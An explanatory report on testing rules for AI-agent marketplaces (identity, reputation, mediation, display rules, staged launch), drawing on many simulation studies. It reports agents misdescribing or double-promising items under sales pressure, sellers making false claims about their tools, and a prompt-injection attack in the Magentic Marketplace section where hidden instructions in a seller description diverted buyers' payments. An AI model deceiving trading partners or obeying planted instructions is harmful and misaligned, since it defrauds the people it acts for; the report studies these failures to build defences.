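The experiment may understate what a buyer could learn from a label. In the earlier version, the label gave the family of the model that bid and judged, but Claude models did the work for everyone, so the label revealed little about the quality of the work. It might reveal much more on a platform where each agent's own model writes the code. A designer could test this by showing some agents correct labels and others randomly assigned ones. If agents favour their supposed family just as much when the labels are random, the label itself causes the favouritism, and hiding it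 would not deprive buyers of useful information.

Hiding the label may not hide the family completely. Liu and colleagues found in the earlier version that proposals from the same family resembled each other more than proposals from different families. A model might learn to recognise its own style, although the near-random trade without labels suggests that these agents didn't act on such similarities.

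### Replacing the poorest agents

Diagon also has a survival rule. In the earlier version, the poorest agent leaves every six rounds and the richest one produces a successor, which inherits its model and skills but not its reputation. Under fast replacement, three agents leave every three rounds. Over 24 rounds, this means 24 replacements instead of 4 in a market with 25 places, a sixfold increase, though Liu and colleagues describe it as tripled pressure.

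Quality and wealth both fell under fast replacement, possibly for several reasons. Each successor starts without a record, so clients have less information when they choose a contractor. Copying the richest agent can also leave too many agents with the same skills. If a coder replaces the last good data analyst, everyone with a data task is worse off. Luck also matters more over short periods. With two new tasks per agent per round, an average agent can complete about six jobs in three rounds, and one expensive failure may be enough to put it last.

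A designer could separate these causes with two sets of runs. In the first, successors would keep their predecessors' records. In the second, the designer would replace each agent with another of the same skill. If inherited records restored quality, the loss of reputation would be the main problem.

Slow replacement may do the same damage later. When Liu and colleagues extended the market to 48 rounds in the earlier version, disputes increased after round 24, which a 24-round test would have missed. They attribute the increase to a less diverse population.

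Removing the poorest agent also scores agents by rank and has the same drawback, because an agent near the bottom can survive by making another agent poorer. A fixed standard, such as a limit on the share of jobs that fail inspection, avoids this. It also lets the platform keep a specialist that earns little because few clients need its skill.

### How displays concentrate trade

A platform that hides model families still has to decide how many sellers a buyer sees and what information appears beside them. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studied these display rules in a simulated freight market. For 30 days, 50 LLM agents acted as shippers (companies with goods to send) and chose among 20 carriers (trucking companies) that followed fixed rules.

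Each day, every shipper had one load and ranked three carriers. The load went to the highest-ranked one with enough space left. If all three were full, the load was not shipped and the shipper bore a cost. Together, the carriers could handle 1.3 times the expected demand. Carriers that turned loads away raised their prices.

On the first day, when GPT-5.4 mini saw all 20 carriers, between 14 and 37 of the 50 shippers put the same one first, depending on the run. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google favoured the same carrier when given the same set. Full trucks and higher prices then spread demand across more carriers, but the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of weight and distance, and the shippers' surplus halved.

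Longer lists made the concentration worse for two of the three models. With up to ten randomly chosen carriers on each list, the three most popular carriers ended up with 26–31% of GPT-5.4 mini's recent first choices. This share rose to 40% with 15 carriers and 43% with 20. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 51% with 20, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 25% and 31% at every length. Much of the rise comes from list length itself, because a carrier that appears on half of the lists can't be the first choice of more than about half of the shippers.

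Short lists therefore spread trade by hiding popular sellers from some buyers. This did little harm here because the carriers' reliability didn't affect whether goods arrived. In a market for code, a buyer who never sees the best programmer may end up with worse work.

Ezaki and colleagues then tried other changes with the full list of 20. Random choice would give the top three carriers about 18% of first choices.

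| Change to the market | Top three carriers' share of first choices |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Show remaining capacity | 29% |
| Mix models from three companies | 41% |
| Keep the list in a fixed order | about 42% |
| Show each carrier's popularity | about 44% |

Showing remaining capacity was the only change that had a clear effect. It also raised the shippers' surplus from 0.19 to 0.41 per unit, mainly because almost no loads were left behind. Total surplus, which includes the carriers' profits, rose from 0.63 to 0.76. So of the shippers' gain of 0.22, about 0.13 was new value and 0.09 came out of the carriers' profits.

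The other changes may have had modest effects that five runs each were too few to detect. Mixing the models probably helps little when they all prefer the same seller. All shippers had the same prompt apart from their stated priority. Real companies' agents would have different instructions and tools, so they would probably choose the same seller less often.

Replacing customer ratings with the carriers' true reliability didn't reduce concentration either. But a shipper in this simulation lost nothing by choosing an unreliable carrier, so this result doesn't show that accurate ratings are useless.

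The limits on capacity also helped newcomers. One carrier with a true reliability of 90% started with a displayed rating of 25%, based on four reviews. Because the favourites were full or expensive, it still got 81 loads, and its rating rose to 84%. A popular software agent may leave no work for newcomers, because its operator can run more copies of it. A platform may then have to reserve some small jobs for agents without a record. It could also show the length of each agent's queue, but this will spread demand only where agents have queues.

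### Keeping cheats from returning under new names

Reserving work for newcomers also helps sellers who cheat and then return under a new identity. Many sellers in the market simulated by Lei and colleagues favoured doing this when an interview question suggested it. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, explain why this is hard to prevent without hurting honest newcomers.

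In their model, players meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two cheats earn nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator earns 2, while the cooperator loses 1. A player who meets a cooperator therefore earns 1 more by cheating than by cooperating.

If players can't change their names, the others can punish a cheat in the next round by cheating it while it cooperates. It then earns −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Let α be the chance that a player leaves the market after any round and so escapes the punishment. Cheating doesn't pay if

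2(1 − α) ≥ 1, so α ≤ 1/2

If players can take new names for free, a cheat can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. The others can restore the punishment by treating every newcomer as badly as a known cheat for one round. But then each honest newcomer who meets an established player also loses 2, while that player gains only 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large market where players sometimes make mistakes, no other equilibrium sustains much more cooperation than this. Free renaming therefore leads players to distrust newcomers, even if nobody is prejudiced.

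A platform can do better by making new names expensive. When buyers pay in advance, a seller earns $30 more from sloppy work on the invoice program than from careful work. If it can cheat three buyers before its reviews deter others, a new name must cost more than $90 to make cheating unprofitable.

| Entry rule | What a cheat loses | What an honest newcomer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee of $100 | $100 for each new name | $100, which keeps out sellers who expect to earn less |
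| Deposit of $100 | The deposit, if a buyer proves the fraud | The use of the money until it leaves |
| Verified principal | Future trade under any name | Identity checks and some loss of privacy |
| Probation | Time spent on small jobs under each new name | Lower income at first |

These rules work well together. If newcomers can have only one unreviewed job at a time, a cheat can defraud one buyer instead of three, and a deposit just above $30 is enough if buyers always prove the fraud. A verified principal could start with an even smaller deposit. However, a company can get around verification by setting up subsidiaries or paying other people to register for it.

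*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for connecting an agent's accounts on several blockchains, keeps penalties attached to the agent's main identity even if it disconnects the account where it misbehaved. Good reputation counts only while the account is connected. An agent therefore can't escape penalties by disconnecting its worst account, but its operator can still abandon the main identity as well, unless creating another one is expensive.

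Under ERC-8004, the open registry for agents, an agent's identity is a transferable digital token, so a cheat could buy a name that has good reviews. But being able to sell its name also gives a seller who is about to leave a reason to keep its record clean. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Steven Tadelis in which trade in names makes reputations less informative but not worthless. A platform that allows such sales should show when the owner last changed and give older reviews less weight. It should do the same when an operator replaces the model behind a name.

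### Proposals and standards for agent identity

The proposals link IDs to different things. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggests giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends the same, so that investigators can tell copies of a model apart, and adds that the IDs should link agents to their principals. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that IDs could link an agent to the sub-agents it creates and let a platform act against the one causing harm.

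Instance IDs help trace errors, but they are a poor basis for reputation because an instance may exist for only a few minutes. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a broader identity that links the operator, the model version, the agent's authority to spend money, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. A buyer could then see whether a good record belongs to the version it is about to hire.

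The published draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) requires much less information about an agent. The agent's registration file must include a name, a description and an image, and it can list addresses where others can reach the agent. It has no required field for the model or the legal owner. In the online discussion of the draft, a developer called the lack of a required model field a big gap, because agents can behave very differently depending on the model they use.

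The registry is large because it is easy to join. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025, since updated) counts 530,266 registrations from 321,100 addresses up to 1 September 2026, and warns that the less an entry costs to create, the less it means. Most entries may not be working agents. Xiong and colleagues found that by May, only 3–15% of registrations, depending on the blockchain, had both a valid file and at least one declared service.

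The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of principals. One operator can open many accounts, while some platforms register thousands of agents through a single account and then transfer them to other owners. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend limiting a reviewer's influence per principal rather than per account. Without verified principals, the registry would have to guess which accounts or agents share a principal, for example from the source of an account's first funds.

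*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest entry rule. Before trading, every agent, including those created by other agents, would need an unforgeable ID in a central directory, linked to its owner's verified legal identity. For high-stakes tasks, an agent would also have to put down a deposit. If it broke the rules, the market could revoke its ID and freeze the deposit. This would make a ban much harder to escape, but nobody has tested the full scheme in a large market.

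Official standards are still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a possible project for NIST, the US standards institute. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the aim as tracing an agent's actions to the person or organisation that authorised them, mainly by adapting existing login and permission standards. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on the subject. In late 2025, it was too early to tell whether agent identity systems would be effective or practical at scale, according to the *International AI Safety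 Report 2025* (2025).

### What identity costs in privacy and openness

A persistent public name can expose private information as well as show whether its owner is honest. If anyone can see what an agent buys, competitors can work out what its principal is planning, and an agent that orders medicine may reveal an illness. ERC-8004 makes such information hard to take back, because nobody can delete the links that the registry stores on the blockchain. Friedman and Resnick point out that online support groups for people with AIDS couldn't function without some anonymity.

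Accountability doesn't always require a public legal name, though. Friedman and Resnick propose certificates that give each person a single pseudonym per market. The issuer checks that nobody gets two, and encryption keeps the pseudonym separate from the person's real name. A cheat then can't return under a new name, even though buyers never learn who they are. Giving each principal one certificate per market would stop cheating agents from returning in the same way, and using a different pseudonym in each market would make it harder to combine a principal's purchases into a profile. But a victim who wants compensation needs a real person or company to claim it from, so somebody must be able to reveal the principal after a serious fraud.

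The operator of a central directory also has power over who may trade, and could reject a competitor's agents or charge high fees for verification. Shops can already exclude an agent they recognise, as Amazon did with Muse. An open registry gives no operator this power but lets in the fake accounts that Xiong and colleagues found. One compromise is to accept certificates from several independent issuers and let rejected applicants appeal. The issuers would have to work together to check for duplicates, or a cheat could get one name from each.

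It makes sense for most platforms to show traders an agent's persistent name and record, keep its model family and version for internal checks, and reveal its principal only when there is a justified claim. For small trades, a name may be enough until the agent seeks larger jobs. Checking the legal owner of an agent that sells two-cent data queries would cost more than the fraud that the check would prevent.

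## Testing the combined rules before launch

Most experiments so far changed one rule at a time, but a real market applies all its rules at once. Two rules that work well separately can fail when combined, usually because one removes information or a cost that the other depends on. A designer therefore has to test the complete set, with a realistic mix of agents, before anyone trades with real money.

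### How one rule can undermine another

Suppose a code market accepts reviews only from buyers and takes a 10% commission on each sale. An operator that buys its own $60 program through a second account pays $6 in commission for each fake review, or $240 for 40.

If the platform now makes purchases free to buyers but still credits sellers with the price minus the commission, the operator receives $54 each time its second account buys from it. It makes $2,160 in total while posting the same 40 fake reviews.

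Testing each rule separately would miss the risk of fake reviews that arises when a market has reviews but buyers don't pay. Fake reviews are expensive when buyers have to pay, and nobody has a reason to write them when the market has no reviews. Free purchases probably make honest reviews less useful too, because a buyer who paid $60 for a program is more likely to have run it than one who got it for free.

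The size of a combined effect is also hard to predict from single-rule tests. In *House Rules*, removing reviews cut purchases from 12.2 to 2.5, while making purchases free raised the number to 32.0. If the two effects add up, a market with free purchases and no reviews would have about 22 purchases. If they multiply, it would have between six and seven. Only a run with both changes could show the actual number.

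Tang and colleagues' tool market gives a real example of a lost signal. They shuffled the list of tools for every question, and the first tool usually got 8–25% of buyers' choices. After sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash had copied one another's descriptions, that share rose to 61–79%. Shuffling gave every seller the same chance of being listed first. If a platform sorted the list by past sales instead, the leading seller would probably stay in the lead regardless of its tool's quality.

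The effect of a rule also depends on who else is in the market. When the sellers in that experiment ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one buyer agent, Claude Code, chose the most capable Amazon tool 90% of the time, while another, Codex, chose it only 8% of the time. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BazaarBench*, found a similar dependence in a simulated second-hand market with 100 agents. They gave 20 agents sales targets and deadlines, then measured the share of these agents' purchases in which the seller had misdescribed the item, didn't own it or had promised it to someone else. That share rose by about ten percentage points when the other 80 agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4 mini, but not when they ran on GPT-5.5.

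### A market with hostile agents

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared seven mechanisms in a market that hostile agents gradually joined. The market started with 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods. It lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 points for each unit of the other two goods it consumed, so a one-for-one swap earned each side 2 points. But an agent could also accept an offer, take the goods and deliver nothing.

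The agents were prompted to maximise only their own points. Four hostile agents that always cheat joined the market after round 50, four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150. The table shows how many points the average honest agent earned.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no hostile agents | Rounds 151–200, 16 hostile agents | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation: the platform carries out the swap | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
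| Rewiring: agents drop partners and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance: software warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Sanctions that agents pay for themselves | 189 | 160 | 685 |

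Mediation here means carrying out the trade, not settling a dispute afterwards. If both sides hand a swap to the mediator, the platform exchanges the goods simultaneously, so neither side can cheat. This is close to escrow with perfect verification, which is possible because the software can check exactly what each side has delivered. The platform couldn't guarantee the quality of code in the same way.

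According to Ng and Shen, mediation succeeded because it prevents cheating, costs nothing and takes only one extra action. Agents used it for 58% of their trades. Contracts also offered protection, but agents had to propose, review and sign them. Agents completed only 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 8,330 under mediation, and breached 21% of the contracts that came due.

The prompt may also have contributed. It described delegation to the mediator as the agents' "strongest tool against defection" and told them to use it with partners who had cheated before. The experiment therefore tests the rule and the advice together, as with the fines in the Cournot market. Mediation also spread the gains less evenly than governance did.

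Mediation was the only mechanism under which honest agents' earnings rose at every stage as hostile agents joined. Ng and Shen describe it as the only one under which honest agents earned more, but earnings under contracts also ended higher than they started. No version ran for 200 rounds without hostile agents, so some of the rise may come from agents learning whom to trust.

Next, Ng and Shen tried to break mediation by having an LLM write the hostile agents' messages, improving its prompt over six versions. The first version backfired, raising the honest agents' total by 14% to 1,773. The next four reduced the total by 2–7%, and the sixth reduced it by about 13%, to 1,350.

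In the sixth version, hostile agents sent honest agents messages that cited a real trade and added a suspicion nobody could check, for example that a regular partner was saving its best prices for someone else. They also made attractive offers and never honoured them. In rounds 51–100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%, but honest agents that still trusted each other could use the mediator safely.

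Ng and Shen conclude that attackers can weaken mediation but not make it fail, but this holds only for attackers that always cheat. A smarter attacker could trade honestly until it had a good record and then cheat on a large deal. The hostile agents also seem to have joined after the other agents had voted on how the mediator works, so they couldn't weaken its rules. Since Ng and Shen attacked only mediation, we don't know how much better it works than an unprotected market under the same attack.

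The ranking is uncertain because each version ran only once. A failed attack coincided with a 14% gain, so chance might also explain mediation's 15% lead over rewiring. The gap between mediation and the agent-paid sanctions is far larger, so it is more likely to be real. DeepSeek has since replaced V3 with its V4 models, so the test needs repeating with current models as well as with more runs.

### Too many options and early offers

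*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when buyers' agents have to search for a seller. The simulated market, built at Microsoft, has 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with an agent. A customer might want a certain dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. A purchase has value to the customer only if it meets every requirement. Consumer welfare is the total value of the successful purchases minus everything customers paid.

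When the agents received the three best matches directly, the strongest models came close to maximum welfare. When they had to search, longer lists of results made them choose worse. As the number of results rose from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The number of agents in the market stayed the same, although the abstract describes the loss in welfare as one of "scale".

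Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents given more results contact more unsuitable businesses, fill their context with irrelevant conversations and then accept a poor early offer. A long list may therefore do less harm if the platform changes how offers arrive.

The table shows how often agents accepted the first of three offers, according to *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's web summary of the study. It also shows what happened when a business hid instructions for the buyer's agent in its own description, an attack called prompt injection.

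| Model | Accepted the first offer | Effect of hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | Almost none |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | Strongest version diverted some payments |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | Diverted all payments |
| GPT-4o | 100% | Diverted all payments |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | Diverted all payments |

These percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each presumably comes from 15 choices. Fifteen choices are enough to show a strong preference for the first offer, but too few to measure the 10- to 30-fold advantage that Bansal and colleagues report, because that figure depends on whether the last offer was chosen once or twice. If the three offers were equally good, taking the first also left the customer no worse off, so a better test would make the last offer the best one.

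Fake awards and invented customer numbers also won extra payments from GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B. Bansal and colleagues list GPT-4.1 among the resistant models, but Microsoft describes it as much more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced all the proprietary models in the study, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models. The closest newer evidence is about how the order of a list affects agents' choices. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between hotels. Five small open models took the first one listed 88–100% of the time, whatever its price or quality, while the other 23, including GPT-5.4, considered the options. But in October 2026, Buecheler and colleagues still found a strong bias towards the first option in their shopping agents. The agents in both tests saw all the options at once, so we don't know whether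 current models would wait for a second offer.

A platform can collect offers until a deadline and show them together in random order, so that sellers can't win by answering a second faster. This gives them more reason to compete on price and quality.

### Finding the right numbers for a rule

After choosing the rules, a designer still has to set their values, such as the size of a deposit or the length of a delay. Theory is the easiest way to narrow these down. For example, if the expected sanction is smaller than the gain from cheating, the designer can tell without a simulation that the sanction is too weak.

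Theory is less reliable at showing that a particular penalty or reward will work. Yang and colleagues point out that a penalty designed for a perfectly rational opponent need not influence an LLM, whose behaviour depends on its prompt. Ng and Shen tested a complaints procedure in which a cheated agent lost 1 point for filing a complaint and gained 3 if the complaint succeeded. Agents should therefore have complained every time they were cheated, but they rarely did.

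Worst-case analysis can also overstate the losses a market is likely to have. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so bidders have a reason to misstate what a trade is worth to them. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) compares the worst losses this could cause with the losses in simulated markets, which were often much smaller. A designer who looked only at the worst case might choose a more complicated auction than the market needs.

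Designers can run short, cheap simulations of many settings, called screening runs, and then test only the best few thoroughly. Ng and Shen propose screening all of their mechanisms with a smaller model. This could find rules that are too complicated for weak agents, but it is a poor way to set prices or deposits, because small models can value things differently from larger ones. In Kireyev's hotel test, GPT-5.4 valued an extra point in the review score at $107 a night, while the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano valued it at $500.

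Screening can also select a setting that was just lucky. If the designer runs 30 equally good settings once each, the best result will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. The designer should therefore test the winner again in new runs and expect a lower score.

An automated search goes further by letting an LLM write and revise the rules. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) compares this method, called evolution, with deliberation, in which the agents propose rules themselves and vote on them every ten rounds. The search tested each candidate set of rules in one simulation and kept the promising ones for further revision. The final comparison covered 180 runs, ten for each version of each game, all with groups of six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B.

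In one game, each agent receives 10 tokens per round and decides how many to contribute to a shared pool. The software multiplies the pool by a fixed number and divides it equally among the agents. If six agents contribute everything and the multiplier is 1.5, each gets 15 tokens back. If the multiplier is 0.75, each gets only 7.5 and would have done better to keep the original 10.

Niranjani and colleagues ran the search with the multiplier at 1.5 and then used the same rules at lower multipliers. The score combines productivity, survival and lack of conflict, and its maximum is about 0.6.

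| Multiplier | No added rules | Deliberation | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved rules required agents to contribute all 10 tokens and to punish anyone who didn't. That was the best approach when the multiplier was 1.5, but the worst at 0.75, where contributing destroys value. The deliberating agents knew the current multiplier and adapted their rules to it. A platform that finds its rules by automated search should therefore repeat the search when fees, prices or costs change.

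In a third game, where agents bartered resources in pairs, the two methods and the version with no added rules all scored between 0.419 and 0.438, with no significant differences. Ten runs per version could easily have missed a small improvement. Niranjani and colleagues think no general rule helps much in bargaining, because the right offer depends on what the other side privately wants.

That conclusion may not apply to a platform's rules. Both methods produced instructions for the agents' prompts rather than institutional rules, which the software enforces. Trading formats are institutional rules, and they changed efficiency by up to 32 percentage points in Chupilkin's experiment. The barter score also counted every rejected offer as conflict, even if rejecting it was sensible, and one of the evolved rules was accordingly to prefer accepting any trade the agent could fulfil. An automated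 search exploits a flawed measure just as a trader would, so the designer has to fix the measure first.

### A test plan

The plan below has six steps, each with a result that should stop the launch until the designer has changed the rules and repeated the tests.

| Step | Stop the launch if |
|---|---|
| 1. State the harm to prevent | Nobody can observe the harm, even in a simulation |
| 2. Fix the measures | Worthless trades improve a measure |
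| 3. Test the baseline, single rules and full set | The full set doesn't reduce the harm, or a smaller set reduces it more |
| 4. Vary models and prompts | The harm exceeds its limit with a model or prompt that traders are likely to use |
| 5. Add hostile agents | An attack is profitable, or honest agents lose by taking part |
| 6. Open with small stakes | Staff can't trace and reverse a staged bad trade, or real losses exceed their limit |

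For a job board, the harm might be that shops pay for code that fails within a month. The designer should also set a limit, such as 2% of paid jobs, before running any tests. Otherwise, the designer may be tempted to pick a limit that the results already meet.

The measures shouldn't improve just because a rule generates more activity. In Ng and Shen's market, agents made more trades with messages only (12,563) than with mediation (8,330), but honest agents earned 22% less. The platform's own records can also mislead. When Wang and colleagues told the 20 test agents in BazaarBench to exploit other traders, the share of agreed deals that the platform recorded as completed hardly changed (86% before, 83% after). The share that also passed an audit fell from 70% to 56%. The audit rejected deals if an inspection would have revealed a missing or misdescribed item. A designer can check a measure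 by adding two agents that only buy empty programs from each other. If the measure improves, the designer needs a different one.

The baseline has to show the harm, because otherwise the rules have nothing to prevent. The designer then tests each rule alone against that baseline, as described earlier. Some rules will probably fail, since four of the seven mechanisms in Ng and Shen's market did worse than messages alone. Six rules that can be on or off give 64 combinations, which may be too many to run. A smaller plan is to test the baseline, each rule alone, the full set, and the full set with one rule removed at a time. That makes 14 versions, or 140 simulations at ten runs per version. If removing free purchases from the full set reduces the number of bad jobs, for example, the designer has found an interaction like the one with fake reviews.

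Models from the same company can give very different answers. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) describes a planned marketplace for remote inspections, whose designers asked simulated customers what they would pay. When GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna simulated the same customer, they chose the same price step only 27% of the time, and their answers differed by an average of $25.40. Both gave document pickup the lowest price, but they gave the highest price to different services.

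The best way to organise agents can also depend on the model. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) organised agents according to seven historical forms of government and gave them ordinary tasks rather than trades. A structure based on Tang-dynasty China, in which a reviewer can send plans back, was the best of the seven with MiniMax M2.5, with 88.2% of tasks completed, but the worst with Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 27.2%.

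The prompts should include the pressure that ordinary principals apply. In BazaarBench, agents tried to promise one item to several buyers 71 times without sales targets and deadlines and 107 times with them, although nobody had asked them to break a rule. In the tool market, Gemini's false claims got worse when the prompt said that revenue depended entirely on being selected, and became mild when the prompt asked it to claim only what the tool returns. A platform that can't control its sellers' prompts should test its rules with the sentence about revenue rather than the request for accurate claims.

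A test with hostile agents needs a model that is willing to cheat. In BazaarBench, hostile instructions raised the share of GPT-5.4's agreed sales that went through with a missing or misdescribed item from 14% to 55%. GPT-5.5's share rose only from 13% to 16%, so a test with GPT-5.5 alone would have made the market look much safer than it was. The designer should also compare the attackers' profits with and without each safeguard. The hostile instructions raised average weekly earnings from $20 to $33 per agent, but under the audit the increase was only from $17.65 to $18.18. Inspection would remove nearly all the profit from cheating, provided it always reveals the problem and the buyer then refuses the item.

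Attackers that follow fixed instructions test only the attacks the designer has thought of. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) propose training an opponent to maximise its profit, giving it no information except how much it earned. The attackers should also be able to do whatever the real market allows, such as building a good record before cheating or returning under a new name.

Once the market opens, spending limits cap how much buyers can lose before anyone notices a fault. If 200 buyers can each spend $20 a day and a fault takes three days to discover, they can lose at most $12,000. The platform can return that money if it holds sellers' payments for a week, but not if it pays sellers immediately by an irreversible method. Before opening, staff should stage a bad trade, find it in the logs and reverse it. The logs should include rejected offers and blocked actions, because a failed attack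 may show what somebody will try next. A person should approve payment for large purchases, in line with Microsoft's advice that agents should assist human decisions rather than replace them.

Even if none of the first 300 trades causes the harm, the true rate could still be about 1%, or higher if most of those trades involve the same few agents. The platform should also watch for signs that appear before buyers lose money. In the tool market, false claims took at most three rewrites to pass the highest level seen with the other seller models, and they did so no later than the round in which buyers' success began to fall. If the signs stay good, the platform can raise the limits gradually. When a widely used model gets a new version, the platform should repeat the tests with that version before raising the limits again.
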